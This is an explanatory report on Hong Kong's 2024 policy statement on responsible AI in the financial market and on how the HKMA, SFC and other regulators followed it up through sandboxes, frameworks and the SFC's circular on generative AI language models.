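# Hong Kong's 2024 policy statement on responsible AI in the financial market

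## What is the policy statement, and what does its dual-track approach say?

The *Policy Statement on Responsible Application of Artificial Intelligence in the Financial Market* is a 12-page document, dated 28 October 2024, from the Financial Services and the Treasury Bureau (FSTB), the government department that sets Hong Kong's financial policy. It explains how the government wants banks, brokers, insurers and other financial firms to use artificial intelligence (AI). It covers AI in general, with particular attention to generative AI, which learns patterns from data and produces new text, images, audio or video.

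The FSTB leaves the day-to-day supervision of firms to specialist regulators, each covering a different industry. The Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA), the city's de facto central bank, supervises banks. The Securities and Futures Commission (SFC) regulates the securities and futures markets and licenses the firms that deal, advise or manage assets in them. The Insurance Authority oversees insurers and the intermediaries who sell their policies. The Mandatory Provident Fund Schemes Authority regulates the compulsory retirement schemes that employers and workers pay into. The Accounting and Financial Reporting Council oversees auditors.

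The government launched the statement at Hong Kong FinTech Week, an annual industry conference. The FSTB and the city's investment promotion agency organised the event, and the Hong Kong Government (2024) listed the HKMA, the SFC and the Insurance Authority as co-organisers. Paul Chan, the Financial Secretary, announced the statement in the opening speech. Christopher Hui, the Secretary for Financial Services and the Treasury, then presented its contents and said the key word was "responsible", according to the organisers' account, Hong Kong FinTech Week (2024). Luanne Lim, chief executive of HSBC Hong Kong, welcomed the policy the same day and said the risks of generative AI grow once a tool is used with customers.

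### Legal standing

The statement sets out policy and creates no legal duty. The FSTB writes that financial institutions "should formulate an AI governance strategy", meaning a plan for how a firm introduces and uses its AI systems, and should take a "risk-based approach", with precautions in proportion to the risk. The FSTB attached no offence, penalty or reporting duty to either recommendation. A bank that ignored the statement might still breach a rule that already binds it.

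The South China Morning Post's *Hong Kong unveils rules for ‘responsible’ AI use* (2024) reported that firms "must" formulate a governance strategy and must also offer advisory and training services. The newspaper cited a government press release, but the Hong Kong Government's *Government issues Policy Statement on Responsible Application of Artificial Intelligence* uses "should". The offer of training came from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, which was opening its own AI model to the industry.

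The policy statement is not binding, so legal obligations have to come from elsewhere. The lawyers Wu and Fu, in *Hong Kong’s emerging AI governance framework*, list the main sources: the Personal Data (Privacy) Ordinance, the licensing and conduct requirements under the Securities and Futures Ordinance, the rules against money laundering and terrorist financing, and common law duties. The FSTB relies on the same body of rules, and maintains that regulators' existing regulations and guidelines already "suitably" reflect the risks of AI. The whole policy depends on that claim. A non-binding statement may be enough if the claim is right, but it does not address any risk that the existing rules miss.

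Hong Kong still had no dedicated AI legislation at the start of December 2026, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's tracker of AI rules. The firm notes that laws on data protection, intellectual property, discrimination and cybersecurity apply to AI by default. The Hong Kong Government has argued that most existing laws apply online in principle and can deal effectively with AI's risks.

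Officials have nonetheless begun to check whether that is so. On 6 March 2026 Paul Lam, the Secretary for Justice, opened a cross-government review of legislation and asked departments to look for "loopholes and deficiencies", according to the government news service's *SJ convenes meeting on AI* (2026). Twelve days later officials told legislators that they had not decided whether to legislate on any individual issue, according to the Hong Kong Government's *LCQ6*. By July they had included "bespoke legislation" among the options, as the Hong Kong Government's *LCQ11* shows. On 2 December Lam said that the reviewers had finished a first pass through more than 600 existing laws and that the government was considering new or amended ones, according to the financial news site 东方财富网's *港府：正考虑完善AI相关法律法规 已初步检视超600条现行法例* (2026). The separate studies that Lam announced cover crime, the safety of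 minors and liability for accidents that AI products cause, and none deals specifically with finance.

### The three Ds and the two tracks

The FSTB bases its approach on three attributes of AI in finance, which it calls the "three Ds". Finance is data-driven, so a technology that analyses data will make firms more efficient and competitive. AI is double-edged because improper use brings considerable risks, and the FSTB says it should complement human judgement, not replace it. AI is also dynamic, by which the FSTB means that it will help new and innovative businesses to grow. The FSTB concludes that policy should promote adoption and address the risks at the same time, which it calls the dual-track approach.

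Law firms disagree about whose approach it is. Clyde & Co's *Policy Statement on Responsible Application of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes the two tracks as an approach the FSTB adopts, while Kennedy and Wong's *Hong Kong's Policy Statement on Responsible Application of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) treats them as a recommendation to the industry. The wording of the press release supports Clyde & Co's reading because it commits the government to the approach. Kennedy and Wong's reading is still close to how the approach works in practice, because firms are responsible for most of the precautions on the second track.

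The three Ds justify having two aims, but they do not settle the choice of instrument, since a legislature could accept all three and still pass an AI act. The government has other grounds for that choice, and the best source for them is Chan (2024), *Speech by FS at Hong Kong FinTech Week 2024*. Chan applied a single principle to blockchain and AI. The government embraces new technologies for the innovations they unlock, but it is mindful of the risks to consumers, investors and the financial system, and so "balanced, proportionate regulation is necessary". Chan argued that such regulation also helps the technologies develop healthily in the long term.

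The same principle led to quite different results for the two technologies. For digital assets, Chan pointed to a licensing regime for trading platforms and a planned law on stablecoins. For AI, Chan offered the policy statement and a promise to assess the risks "from time to time, and mitigate them". Chan did not explain the difference in the speech. A plausible explanation is that a crypto exchange was a new kind of business that fell largely outside existing licences, whereas a bank that installs a chatbot is already supervised.

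The other reason is speed, because a regulator can revise a circular, the notice that tells firms how to meet their obligations, without waiting for the legislature. In the Hong Kong Government press release, Chan described AI as "constantly evolving" and said that officials would watch the market and draw on Mainland and overseas experience. Competition was also a motive. Chan wanted to use Hong Kong's position as a place where Mainland and international data meet, and Hui warned of AI's "hidden risks" while promising clear regulatory frameworks to help the industry seize the opportunity. Kenneth Hui of the law firm Simmons & Simmons, quoted in the South China Morning Post, compared the statement with the European Union's AI Act and Singapore's guidelines. The statement is much closer to guidelines than to the EU's act, which is a statute with fines.

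On the promotion track, the FSTB lists six opportunities: research and analysis to support investment decisions, portfolio management, round-the-clock customer service, risk assessment, fraud and money-laundering detection, and automation of routine work. Firms were already doing much of this by 2024. An annex describes banks that use AI to check identities and assess credit, securities firms that use it to analyse news sentiment and social media trends, and auditors that use AI to spot irregularities in financial data.

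To show the industry's interest in generative AI, the FSTB cites a 2023 survey by Finastra, a financial software company. The survey put adoption among Hong Kong's financial institutions at 38%, the highest of any market surveyed, against a global average of 26%. These figures roughly indicate how many institutions had started using generative AI, but they don't measure how heavily the institutions used it, and they come from a company that sells software to the industry.

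### Six risks and their remedies

In paragraph 12 of the statement, the FSTB sets out seven groups of risk and measures against most of them. Six are covered here. The threat to financial stability is covered separately afterwards because the proposed measure doesn't address much of that risk. The measures work best where a firm controls what can go wrong.

AI applications rely on large amounts of data, some of it personal or confidential. The FSTB wants firms to protect both the data and the model itself, since attackers may try to manipulate a model into producing wrong outputs. Firms should also comply with privacy law and respect intellectual property. A bank can do most of this for the records it holds, but much less for the material an outside supplier used to train a model before the bank bought access to it. The copyright rules were also unsettled when the statement appeared, because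 the government had finished a public consultation on AI and the Copyright Ordinance only the month before.

The second group covers bias and hallucination, which is output that seems plausible but is false or has no basis in the source data. For bias, the FSTB recommends balanced and representative training data, because a model trained on a narrow sample may generalise unfairly. For hallucination, it recommends a "human-in-the-loop" approach, in which "human actors retain control of the decision-making process" so that they can prevent and correct the AI's errors. The FSTB is right to separate the two problems, although Clyde & Co present better training data as the answer to both. By the FSTB's own account, a model finds patterns and makes predictions without necessarily understanding how the facts relate, so good data will not prevent every false answer. Human review can also fail, because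 a hallucination looks realistic and a reviewer who reads only the output may pass it. Review works when the reviewer has the source documents, the time to consult them and the authority to reject the result. The FSTB also asks for continuous monitoring, since a model's performance can degrade over time (model drift).

The FSTB makes two requests on transparency. Firms that build models, especially for business decisions, should define the key principles behind the algorithms to reduce the danger of discrimination or unfair treatment. Firms should also keep customers well informed about how far they use AI, so that people can understand what happens to their data and exercise control over it. Kennedy and Wong write that firms "need to disclose" their use of AI, which is firmer than the original. This disclosure helps customers who want to withhold personal information, but it is less useful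 to someone whose loan application a model has scored badly, because knowing that a bank used AI does not explain the refusal. The FSTB mentions explainable AI, meaning methods that let people understand a model's outputs, only as a development for regulators to follow. The statement gives customers no right to an explanation or to a second decision by a person.

Fraud differs from these three because the wrongdoer is outside the firm, where the firm's governance strategy does not apply. The FSTB cites the use of deepfakes, which are realistic fake videos and images, to lure investors into fraudulent schemes. It recommends better AI detection systems and the sharing of methods across the industry. An alert already in operation warned bank customers when police information marked a payee as high-risk, and the police and the HKMA extended it to internet banking and branch transactions in August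 2024. Total losses from all kinds of scams in Hong Kong, not only deepfakes, nearly doubled in 2023 to HK$9.18 billion, the South China Morning Post reported. By September 2026, the government was planning measures beyond detection that firms could not take themselves. The Chief Executive's annual Policy Address included plans for a power to take down suspected financial scams online and a study of legislation on deepfake crime, according to the official summary *普及人工智能 建設國際創科中心* (2026).

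The FSTB lists unequal access to AI among the dangers. It worries that small and medium-sized financial institutions and accounting firms may lack the resources to use AI models and so lose ground to multinational competitors. This concern is about competition, so it belongs more naturally on the promotion track than in a list of dangers. Paragraph 12 contains no remedy for it. The closest thing to one comes later in the document, where the university offers its InvestLM model and computing resources to the industry.

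The last group is job displacement. The FSTB expects AI to threaten low-end repetitive roles and also middle managers who oversee operations and data analysis. It proposes retraining, but gives no target, budget or responsible body in that paragraph. The support it describes elsewhere is mostly for developing financial technology specialists, which may do little for a clerk who has lost their job. The FSTB also relies on human oversight to catch AI's mistakes, yet it expects AI to affect the jobs of some managers who now oversee operations. It hopes automation will free staff for supervision and quality assurance, but firms could equally cut jobs instead. The FSTB lists job security among the things that matter for responsible use of AI, but it does not ask firms to keep their staff.

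### Financial stability: system-wide risks, firm-level remedy

The FSTB identifies two ways AI could threaten the financial system as a whole. The first is concentration. Training a large model takes so much data and computing power that only big cloud companies can do it, so many financial firms come to depend on a few suppliers. The second is herding, in which models that share data sources and modelling methods may behave alike. To address both, it says each financial institution should have a contingency plan so it can keep operating if a supplier or model fails.

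This partly makes sense for a supplier's outage, because a bank that can switch to another provider, or back to manual work, will keep serving its customers while the first provider recovers. But each bank writes its plan alone. If twenty banks name the same second provider, they may all switch to it at once, and the plan could fail even if it would have worked for a single bank.

The remedy hardly applies to herding, which can happen without any system failing. If many asset managers hold the same shares and use models trained on the same prices and news, bad news can lead every model to recommend selling. The selling pushes the price down, the models treat the fall as a further warning, and they recommend selling more. No contingency plan takes effect, because the systems are running and the suppliers are online. Each manager's decision may be prudent on its own, but the decisions cause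 damage when made together.

Market swings can grow sharply when firms' trades are correlated. Suppose 100 firms each trade an amount that varies from day to day with a standard deviation of σ, and let ρ be the correlation between any two firms' trades, from 0 for independent to 1 for identical. The standard deviation of their combined trading is then σ√(100 + 9,900ρ). This is 10σ when the firms' models are independent (ρ = 0), because most of the buying and selling cancels out, and about 71σ when ρ is 0.5. The market then has to absorb swings seven times as large, although no single firm trades more erratically. A firm can estimate σ from its own records but not ρ, so even a careful risk manager could miss the change. Backup plans might make matters worse, because if every firm switches its models off when the market falls, sellers will have trouble finding buyers.

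The remedy for unequal access also makes the small firms that adopt it more alike, because they share one university model, though it gives them a tool they could not have built. The FSTB envisages firms fine-tuning the model, which could restore some variety. The effect of this similarity is probably small while large institutions dominate trading. Paragraph 12 lists the two items together, but the FSTB does not discuss how they interact.

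Measures against herding require a body that can observe many firms at once. A regulator could survey which models and suppliers firms use, run stress tests in which firms sell together, or halt trading when prices fall too fast. The FSTB says that regulators will monitor AI adoption, and it notes that the SFC sits on an international working group reviewing AI's effects on financial stability, among other topics. It does not commit anyone to a specific measure against herding.

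Like Hong Kong, the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the global financial system, aims its advice at individual firms. MLex's *Global financial watchdog sets out 12-point plan for responsible AI adoption* reports that the board has proposed 12 practices to help financial institutions adopt AI responsibly. Supplier concentration is even harder to address this way. A technology company that only sells models or computing power generally needs no licence from any of Hong Kong's five financial regulators, so their rules affect it mainly through its contracts with customers.

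## What did the statement ask of regulators, and what have they done?

The FSTB claims that existing rules already reflect AI's risks, and it promises in paragraph 15 of the policy statement that regulators will keep reviewing those rules as the technology changes. In paragraph 16, it gives each of the five regulators further work. Only two of these tasks have a date. The SFC was to issue a circular on generative AI by November 2024, and the HKMA was to publish a study of banking skills in 2025.

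### The rules the FSTB relied on

A footnote to paragraph 15 lists the documents behind the claim, most of them for banks. The oldest are two HKMA circulars from 2019. *High-level Principles on Artificial Intelligence* went to the chief executives of all the city's banks and set out 12 principles, and the HKMA stressed that directors and senior managers remain accountable for AI-driven decisions, according to Asian Private Banker's *HKMA stresses senior management accountability for AI-driven decisions*. The other circular, on consumer protection, sets out principles of governance and accountability, fairness, transparency and disclosure, and data privacy and protection, according to the HKMA's *Keynote Speech at “Risk & Compliance Re-imagined” Seminar* (2025).

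Both circulars predate the public release of generative AI products in 2022. The HKMA partly addressed this in 2024 with a circular on generative AI in customer-facing applications. Under the circular, banks should let customers opt out of generative AI and ensure that models do not disadvantage particular groups of consumers, Shen reported in the South China Morning Post. The opt-out goes further than the policy statement, in which the FSTB asks firms to keep customers informed about AI but does not ask them to offer one.

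Most banks did not yet offer customers generative AI tools. They mainly used off-the-shelf products for internal chatbots, coding, translation and summaries, according to Global Finance's *Hong Kong Bank Regulator Updates GenAI Guidelines*. It was sensible to write the customer rules early, but internal tools can harm customers too. If a loan officer asks a chatbot to summarise an application and the summary leaves out a source of income, the bank may refuse the loan even though the applicant never dealt with an AI system and had nothing to opt out of. In such cases the bank has to rely on the broader principles of 2019.

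The footnote has much less on the other industries. In 2023 the Insurance Authority set out what insurers and intermediaries must do when they use chatbots. It applied the licensing rules for selling and advising on insurance (the "regulated activities" regime) and reminded firms to treat customers fairly and let them make fully informed decisions. In February 2024 the Mandatory Provident Fund Schemes Authority issued guidance on robo-advisers, automated services that recommend investments. For securities firms, the FSTB says the SFC's existing rules already cover AI's risks, and the footnote lists nothing for auditors.

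These documents are a poor match for the uses in the FSTB's own annex, where insurers use AI to assess risks and detect fraud. Guidance on chatbots helps customers whom a chatbot misled about a policy, but it does little for those who pay too much because a model misjudged their risk, or whose honest claims a fraud detector flagged. General duties of fair treatment may well cover both of these groups, since a rule can apply to AI without mentioning it. But the FSTB doesn't make that argument in the footnote, and the claim depends on it.

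Two of the commitments in paragraph 16 also cast some doubt on the FSTB's claim that the rules were suitable, because they involved fact-finding that was still to come. The Insurance Authority was going to survey insurers' use of technology, with a focus on AI, and the Accounting and Financial Reporting Council was going to assess the risks of AI at audit firms. Perhaps the FSTB only meant that the rules were good enough to start with, which would fit its promise of continuous review.

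### From the first sandbox to Sandbox++

The HKMA had already begun its biggest commitment, the Generative AI Sandbox, when the FSTB included it in the statement. The HKMA launched the sandbox in August 2024 with Cyberport, a government-funded technology hub. A bank proposes a use for generative AI and, if selected, tests it with technical help and feedback from its supervisor. The bank also gets free computing power, which the HKMA's *Transformation of Hong Kong’s Banking Sector under “Fintech 2025”* (2025) presents as a way to meet the heavy processing demands of checking a model's accuracy and consistency.

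The first round of trials ran from early 2025 to 31 October 2025. That day, the HKMA (2025) sent all banks a report on what the participants had learned about preparing data, fine-tuning models, evaluating their output and monitoring them afterwards. Banks outside the scheme therefore waited more than 14 months after its launch for these lessons, a long time in a field where new models appear every few months.

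The results from that round are encouraging but limited. According to Marketing-Interactive, 86% of users rated the systems positively, and users judged over 70% of the AI's credit assessments useful. These ratings don't measure how often the assessments were right, since a busy loan officer could find a confident, well-written assessment useful even if it contained an error. Up to 30% of the assessments also fell short of "useful", so a bank would still need someone to read every one.

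The HKMA chose 27 use cases from more than 60 proposals for the second round, which it announced on 15 October 2025. They came from 20 banks and 14 technology partners. The focus moved from what AI can do to whether banks can run it safely, and one theme was "AI against AI", in which firms use AI systems to control the risks of other AI systems. The tests had finished by 15 October 2026. More than 60% of the use cases explored agentic AI, which carries out steps towards a goal with limited human instruction (卢, 2026, *香港金管局出台AI监管框架 推动银行业负责任运用AI*). HSBC has used the sandbox to test a system that turns text into sign language for customers with hearing impairments, and another that spots deepfake photos and altered documents during verification.

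Until 2026 the generative AI sandbox was open only to banks. On 5 March 2026 the HKMA, SFC, IA and MPFA opened it to securities firms, insurers, insurance brokers, pension trustees and issuers of stored-value payment products in their *Joint Circular on the Expansion of Generative Artificial Intelligence Sandbox* (2026). They named the first participants in the enlarged scheme, GenA.I. Sandbox++, on 27 August. According to the HKMA's *First cohort of GenA.I. Sandbox++*, they selected 36 use cases from nearly 100 proposals, involving 30 financial institutions and 27 technology partners. The projects focus on agentic AI and cover whole processes, such as taking on a new customer or handling an insurance claim. Trials were due to begin later in the year, more than two years after banks got their sandbox.

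Proposals rose by more than half between the two rounds, but many more kinds of firm could apply the second time, so the increase isn't good evidence that banks became more enthusiastic. The regulators accepted a little over a third of the proposals in the second round, down from somewhat under half in the first.

The scheme may be of limited help to the small firms the FSTB was worried about. It offers the free computing they lack, but the regulators ranked proposals by innovation, technical complexity and potential value to the industry, and a large bank with its own AI team will usually find it easier to propose something technically complex. Small firms can still learn from the published reports if they have staff who can apply them. Governance may be a harder problem for them than access. Lai (2026), in *Hong Kong regulatory approach seen as supportive for agentic AI*, reported in November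 that the industry welcomed the HKMA's latest paper but that smaller banks could struggle with model governance, the work of checking and controlling the models a bank uses.

Regulators could also use the sandbox to study supplier concentration. The count of 27 technology partners for 30 institutions may understate it, because several partners may have built their products on the same underlying model. A single failure could then affect many firms, so regulators would have to ask about the models as well as the partners. Herding is harder to study in a sandbox because it depends on how many firms' systems behave together in a real market.

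The HKMA's other specific task in paragraph 16 was to update its skills study, *Capacity Building for Future Banking*, to identify gaps in the banking workforce for 2026 to 2030. The HKMA had also updated its supervisory manual in 2024 to advise banks on staffing and training as AI develops. Both bear on the FSTB's worry about job losses, though the study covers what banks will need and is not a plan for workers who lose their jobs.

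### The HKMA's framework of October 2026

The HKMA has kept adding to its guidance, as promised in paragraph 15. On 15 October 2026 it published the "ART" (accountability, resilience and trust) framework for banks' use of AI. Arthur Yuen, the HKMA's deputy chief executive, said the framework gives banks a clear foundation for developing and deploying AI responsibly, and that they should combine innovation with clear responsibilities, resilient operations and effective human oversight, 卢 reported.

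Most of these principles are not new. Accountability was already central to the 2019 circular, and the FSTB named accountability, operational resilience and human oversight among its priorities in 2024. How useful the framework is to a bank will depend on how specific it makes those principles. "Clear responsibilities", for example, could mean that a bank names one executive who answers for each important system, which a supervisor can check quite easily, or merely that it mentions AI in an existing committee's terms of reference.

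The HKMA left at least one concrete measure for later, a registry of banks' important AI agents. In the same announcement, it raised the registry only as a topic for a coming discussion paper, according to EconoTimes' *Hong Kong Launches Project SAGE to Study AI Agents in Finance* (2026). The paper came out on 2 November. Contestability's response, *Making agentic banking decisions contestable*, notes that the paper contains preliminary views and creates no new obligations.

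In paragraph 15, the FSTB said regulators would review and update their rules to keep pace with developments such as explainable AI. According to the Hong Kong Government, the first sandbox round led to Project Noor, in which the HKMA is working with the Bank for International Settlements' Innovation Hub and other regulators on a toolkit for explaining AI. Such a toolkit would make it easier for a bank to explain why a model turned down a loan, but would not require the bank to do so.

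The HKMA has been firmer where it wants banks to adopt AI. The HKMA (2026) noted in a circular of 22 June that banks with significant operations in Hong Kong had submitted implementation plans for its programme on using AI against money laundering. It told them to keep the plans under review and report progress when asked, and it arranged a workshop on agentic AI for the next day. The HKMA also expects banks to write formal long-term business plans that address agentic AI and other new technologies, according to Linklaters' *Asia financial regulatory bulletin April 2026* (2026).

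This makes the promotion track more than encouragement, at least in banking, because a bank will hesitate to tell its supervisor that it has no plan for AI. There is a good case for some pressure, since criminals use AI too and a bank with outdated monitoring may miss them. But a bank might adopt a system it cannot yet manage in order to have something to report, and the HKMA would then have to judge the risks of a project it had asked for.

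### Insurers, pension trustees and auditors

The Insurance Authority's commitments were fairly concrete. Besides the survey, it was expanding its cybersecurity guideline to include a framework for assessing insurers' resilience to cyberattacks. This should help protect insurers' data and models, but it wouldn't detect unfair pricing by a secure model. The survey could have a wider effect, because it would show the regulator whether it should still focus on chatbots. The authority has since taken part in Sandbox++, and its chief executive, Clement Cheung, has promised to expand a separate AI Cohort Programme.

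The pension regulator promised less. It would "keep monitoring" AI in the pension industry and issue guidance "if necessary". It could keep this promise without publishing anything, which may be reasonable if pension trustees make little use of AI. Its main visible step beyond this is Sandbox++, where trustees and intermediaries are testing ways to run schemes more efficiently and deal with members.

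The Accounting and Financial Reporting Council undertook to develop guidance for auditors that would support the use of AI while protecting audit quality. This was potentially the most useful of the three, because the FSTB could point to no earlier guidance for auditors. An auditor who relies on AI to find irregularities needs to know how much checking is enough, and investors who read the accounts can't check that work themselves.

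In January 2026, the government's Digital Policy Office (2026) listed the policy statement, three HKMA documents and one from the SFC under sector-specific guidelines, but none from the other three regulators. The list is incomplete: it omits, for example, the pension regulator's robo-adviser circular, which the FSTB had cited. Still, it suggests that officials think of AI guidance in finance mainly as a matter for banks and securities firms.

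### InvestLM and shared computing

The FSTB's main offer to firms with little technology of their own was InvestLM, the language model from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. A firm could install the model on its own machines, or use it on the university's computers through a web page or a software connection. Firms could also fine-tune it for Hong Kong's market rules and languages.

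A firm that installs the model can keep client data in-house, but it needs suitable hardware and people to run it. Using the web page takes almost no equipment or technical staff, so it suits a small broker or accounting firm best, but whatever employees type goes to an outside computer. The firm would have to work out what client information it may send before the web page could save it any time. The FSTB encouraged firms to use InvestLM and similar models but set no target for take-up.

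A year later, in its Fintech 2030 strategy of November 2025, the HKMA (2025) announced a similar but larger plan to develop shared AI infrastructure and finance-specific models with the industry. This suggests that the HKMA still saw an unmet need, although it may just have wanted models for more purposes than InvestLM serves.

### What the adoption surveys measure

Surveys show that many more financial firms now use AI or say they will. The FSTB began with Finastra's figure of 38% for 2023, and the HKMA has published its own figures.

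| Source | Who answered | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finastra, 2023 | Financial institutions | Adoption of generative AI | 38% |
| HKMA survey reported by Global Finance, 2024 | Banks | Using generative AI or planning to | 39% |
| HKMA speech, October 2025 | Financial institutions | At least one generative AI use in place, or a pilot | 75% |
| HKMA article, October 2025 | Banks | Any AI integrated into operations | 75%, up from 59% in 2022 |

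The table's figures don't all measure the same thing, so they don't show a single upward trend. Of the two 75% figures, one covers institutions across the financial sector and counts generative AI, including pilots. The other covers banks and counts any AI, which could be a fraud detector that a bank installed years ago.

The wording can also distort how fast adoption appears to be growing. The 39% for banks in 2024 includes those that were only planning to use generative AI, whereas the 75% in the October 2025 speech includes only institutions that were at least piloting it. That difference alone would make the actual rise larger than it looks, but the speech covered institutions across financial services, so part of the gap may come from asking different firms. The HKMA also projected in the speech that the 75% would reach 87% within three to five years. A later survey that counted plans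 as well could exceed 87% without any more firms using the technology.

A survey's overall figure also depends on the mix of firms it reaches. Suppose that 80% of large firms and 60% of small ones use generative AI. The overall figure is 72% if 60% of the firms surveyed are large, but 62% if only 10% are. Two surveys can therefore differ by ten points simply because one reached more large firms. These percentages also don't measure how much work firms give to AI, since a bank with one pilot counts the same as a bank that uses AI in every department.

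The nearest thing to a consistent series is the HKMA's figure for banks, which rose from 59% in 2022 to 75% in 2025. The policy statement came out between those dates, in October 2024, and with only two points we can't tell whether adoption sped up afterwards or was already rising just as fast. Banks also had other reasons to adopt AI, because the models were improving quickly and their competitors were buying them. Crediting the policy with part of the rise would require yearly answers to the same question, preferably alongside figures from a similar financial centre that had no such policy. The sandbox probably did help its participants directly, but they are a small group who volunteered because they already wanted to use AI.

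## How did the SFC's circular apply the policy to securities firms?

On 12 November 2024, 15 days after the policy statement, the SFC issued the circular that the FSTB had promised. The SFC wanted to remind firms of the existing rules and of the opportunities and risks of generative AI. The circular deals with generative AI language models. ComplianceDirect (2024) reprinted its main text in an industry newsletter.

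Freshfields' *Hong Kong financial regulators issue rules on the use of AI* (2024) describes the circular as giving effect to the FSTB's policy direction, and the SFC did deliver what the FSTB had promised and take the same risk-based approach. But the SFC almost certainly began work well before the policy statement came out. It had already asked a range of local and international firms how they used language models, and it seems to have softened its wording on validation after feedback from the industry, according to DigiconAsia. The main text of the circular doesn't mention the policy statement, and the circular's authority doesn't depend on it.

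### Legal basis

The SFC built the circular on rules that already bound the firms, in effect spelling out what their general duties mean when they use a language model. Debevoise's *Helpful Guidance on Managing AI-Related Cybersecurity Risks from Hong Kong’s SFC* (2024) names two sets of these rules, the Code of Conduct and the Management, Supervision and Internal Control Guidelines. The Code's broad duties include acting with due skill, care and diligence (General Principle 2) and having adequate resources (General Principle 3). The SFC cited both principles on 25 November 2024, when it told asset managers how to vet the suppliers of environmental and social ratings. It had used much the same language about AI suppliers two weeks earlier.

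The SFC writes of "requirements" and "full compliance", but its circular is not legislation, and breaching it is not in itself an offence. Freshfields calls the circular mandatory and says that the HKMA's circulars on AI are not legally binding, which overstates the difference. A firm that ignores the SFC's circular still risks enforcement, as DigiconAsia warns, because the SFC can treat the failure as a sign that the firm broke the underlying conduct rules or is no longer fit to hold a licence. Under the Securities and Futures Ordinance, the SFC can reprimand or fine a firm for misconduct and suspend or revoke its licence.

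A firm can't defend itself by blaming the model. In June 2023, SFC chief executive Julia Leung told fund managers that the SFC would hold "the licensed firm", not the AI, responsible for any conduct breach, according to KPMG's *Hong Kong regulator reminds industry to ensure generative AI is used responsibly* (2023). MinterEllison's *SFC Stresses the Importance of Human Oversight in Using AI* reads the circular as saying that if a model gives a client wrong information, the firm is at fault for failing to verify it. It also notes that this approach is not new.

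### Scope and start date

The circular applies to licensed corporations, firms that hold an SFC licence, when they offer services or functions that rely on an AI language model "in relation to their regulated activities". These activities include dealing in securities, advising on them and managing assets. Debevoise adds that for virtual asset trading platforms, the activities include off-platform trading. A firm has to meet the SFC's expectations whether it built the model itself, got it from a company in the same group, bought it from a supplier or downloaded an open-source one.

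The circular covers only language models, while the policy statement covers AI in general. A trading algorithm that learns from prices and never handles language falls outside the circular, even if it could lose clients far more money than a chatbot. The SFC singled out language models because they take instructions in ordinary language, so firms with no experience of AI can start using them before they have proper controls. It also worries that people will accept the models' human-like answers without checking them.

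The circular took effect immediately, but the SFC recognised that some firms would need time to update their policies and promised a "pragmatic approach" in assessing compliance. This was sensible because firms were already using AI models for client chatbots, research reports, investment signals and computer code, but it left them unsure how long the leniency would last.

### The four core principles

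Senior management is responsible for putting policies and controls in place for a model's whole life, from design and testing until the firm stops using it. Managers should also make sure that the responsible staff in business, risk, compliance and technology understand AI, data science, model risk and the firm's own field. The compliance function should assess whether a model could cause the firm to break other rules. A firm may delegate tasks such as validation to another company in its group, but it remains responsible for the result.

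The SFC does not explicitly require training, as Debevoise's *Helpful Guidance on Managing (Non-Cybersecurity) AI Risks from Hong Kong’s SFC* (2024) points out, but most firms probably could not meet the competence standard without it.

Core Principle 2, on model risk, contains most of the technical requirements. A firm should validate a model before approving it and again after any material change. It should test the whole system, from the user's question to the final answer, because parts other than the model can cause errors. In retrieval-augmented generation, for example, a system searches the firm's documents and passes the relevant passages to the model. If the search returns last year's accounts instead of this year's, the model may summarise them accurately and still give a wrong answer. The firm should then monitor the model's performance, particularly after the market shifts, and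 record the results.

The SFC expects more of firms that develop or customise a model. Customisation includes fine-tuning, filtering the model's output and retrieval-augmented generation, so a small broker that connects a chatbot to its own research library counts as a developer even if it wrote none of the model's code. Where practicable, these firms should keep the people who build the system separate from those who validate and monitor it. A firm that uses an off-the-shelf product and only adjusts basic settings, such as how varied the answers are, does not have to meet these development requirements but still has to validate and monitor the product.

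Core Principle 3 covers cybersecurity and data. Firms should encrypt non-public data, control what confidential information staff type into a model and be ready to suspend a model after an intrusion. Where practicable, they should also periodically attack their own systems to find weaknesses. Language models create an unusual danger because they can memorise parts of their training data, which an attacker may then extract with well-chosen questions. A firm that fine-tunes a model on client emails could leak them this way without anyone breaking into its database. In a later circular, the SFC repeated its warning that firms' own language models can amplify cyber risks, according to Davis Polk's *Hong Kong SFC calls for enhanced cybersecurity measures to combat AI-enabled cyberattacks*.

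Core Principle 4 covers outside suppliers. A firm should check that a supplier has the skills and controls to deliver an acceptable service, and should keep checking. The firm and supplier should be clear about who handles which cybersecurity risks. The firm should also consider what would happen if the supplier broke privacy or copyright law, and whether the supplier would compensate it for any legal claims. The firm should list the outside software in its system and have a contingency plan in case the service stops. If an open-source model has no identifiable supplier, the firm still has to validate and monitor it.

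### High-risk uses

A firm may apply all four principles in proportion to the risk of each use. The SFC generally treats a use as high-risk if a language model provides investment recommendations, advice or research to investors or clients, because a faulty answer may lead a firm to recommend an unsuitable product or may mislead an investor who is making a decision. Each firm should also identify other high-risk uses by considering how badly a wrong answer could hurt a client.

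The SFC expects four extra precautions for these uses:

- The firm should validate and monitor the model so as to raise its factual accuracy to a level that suits the use.
- A person should review the output for factual accuracy before it reaches the user.
- The firm should test the model with differently worded prompts that mean the same thing, since the wording alone can change a model's answer.
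- The firm should tell clients that they are dealing with AI, and that its output may be inaccurate, every time they use it. For other client-facing tools, one prominent notice at the start may be enough.

The test with varied prompts can also expose a model's tendency to echo a user's opinion, right or wrong, which the SFC classes as a form of hallucination. A client who asks "This share is a good buy, isn't it?" should get the same assessment as one who asks "Is this share a good buy?"

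The SFC also reminds firms planning high-risk uses of AI that the Securities and Futures (Licensing and Registration) (Information) Rules already require them to notify it of significant changes in their business or services. The circular does not require firms to report every change to an AI model, although Freshfields lists such a duty. A broker that starts offering automated advice should probably notify the SFC, but a routine software update would not normally need a notice. Clifford Chance's *SFC's Circular to licensed corporations* (2024) notes that the SFC encourages firms to discuss their plans for high-risk uses with it early.

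### One model, two uses

Suppose a broker buys access to a language model and lets its analysts use it to summarise internal research documents. Later, it puts the same model on its website, where clients can ask which shares to buy. The table compares what the SFC expects in each case.

| Precaution | Summarising internal documents | Telling clients which shares to buy |
|---|---|---|
| Validation and monitoring | Yes, in proportion to a modest risk | Yes, with accuracy high enough for investment advice |
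| Human review | No specific requirement | A person checks the facts before the client sees the answer |
| Tests with varied prompts | No specific requirement | Yes |
| Notice that the user is dealing with AI | No, because clients don't use the tool | Yes, at every interaction |
| Notice to the SFC | Unlikely | Yes, if the change to the broker's services is significant |
| Supplier checks and contingency plan | Yes, in proportion to the risk | Yes, and more thorough |

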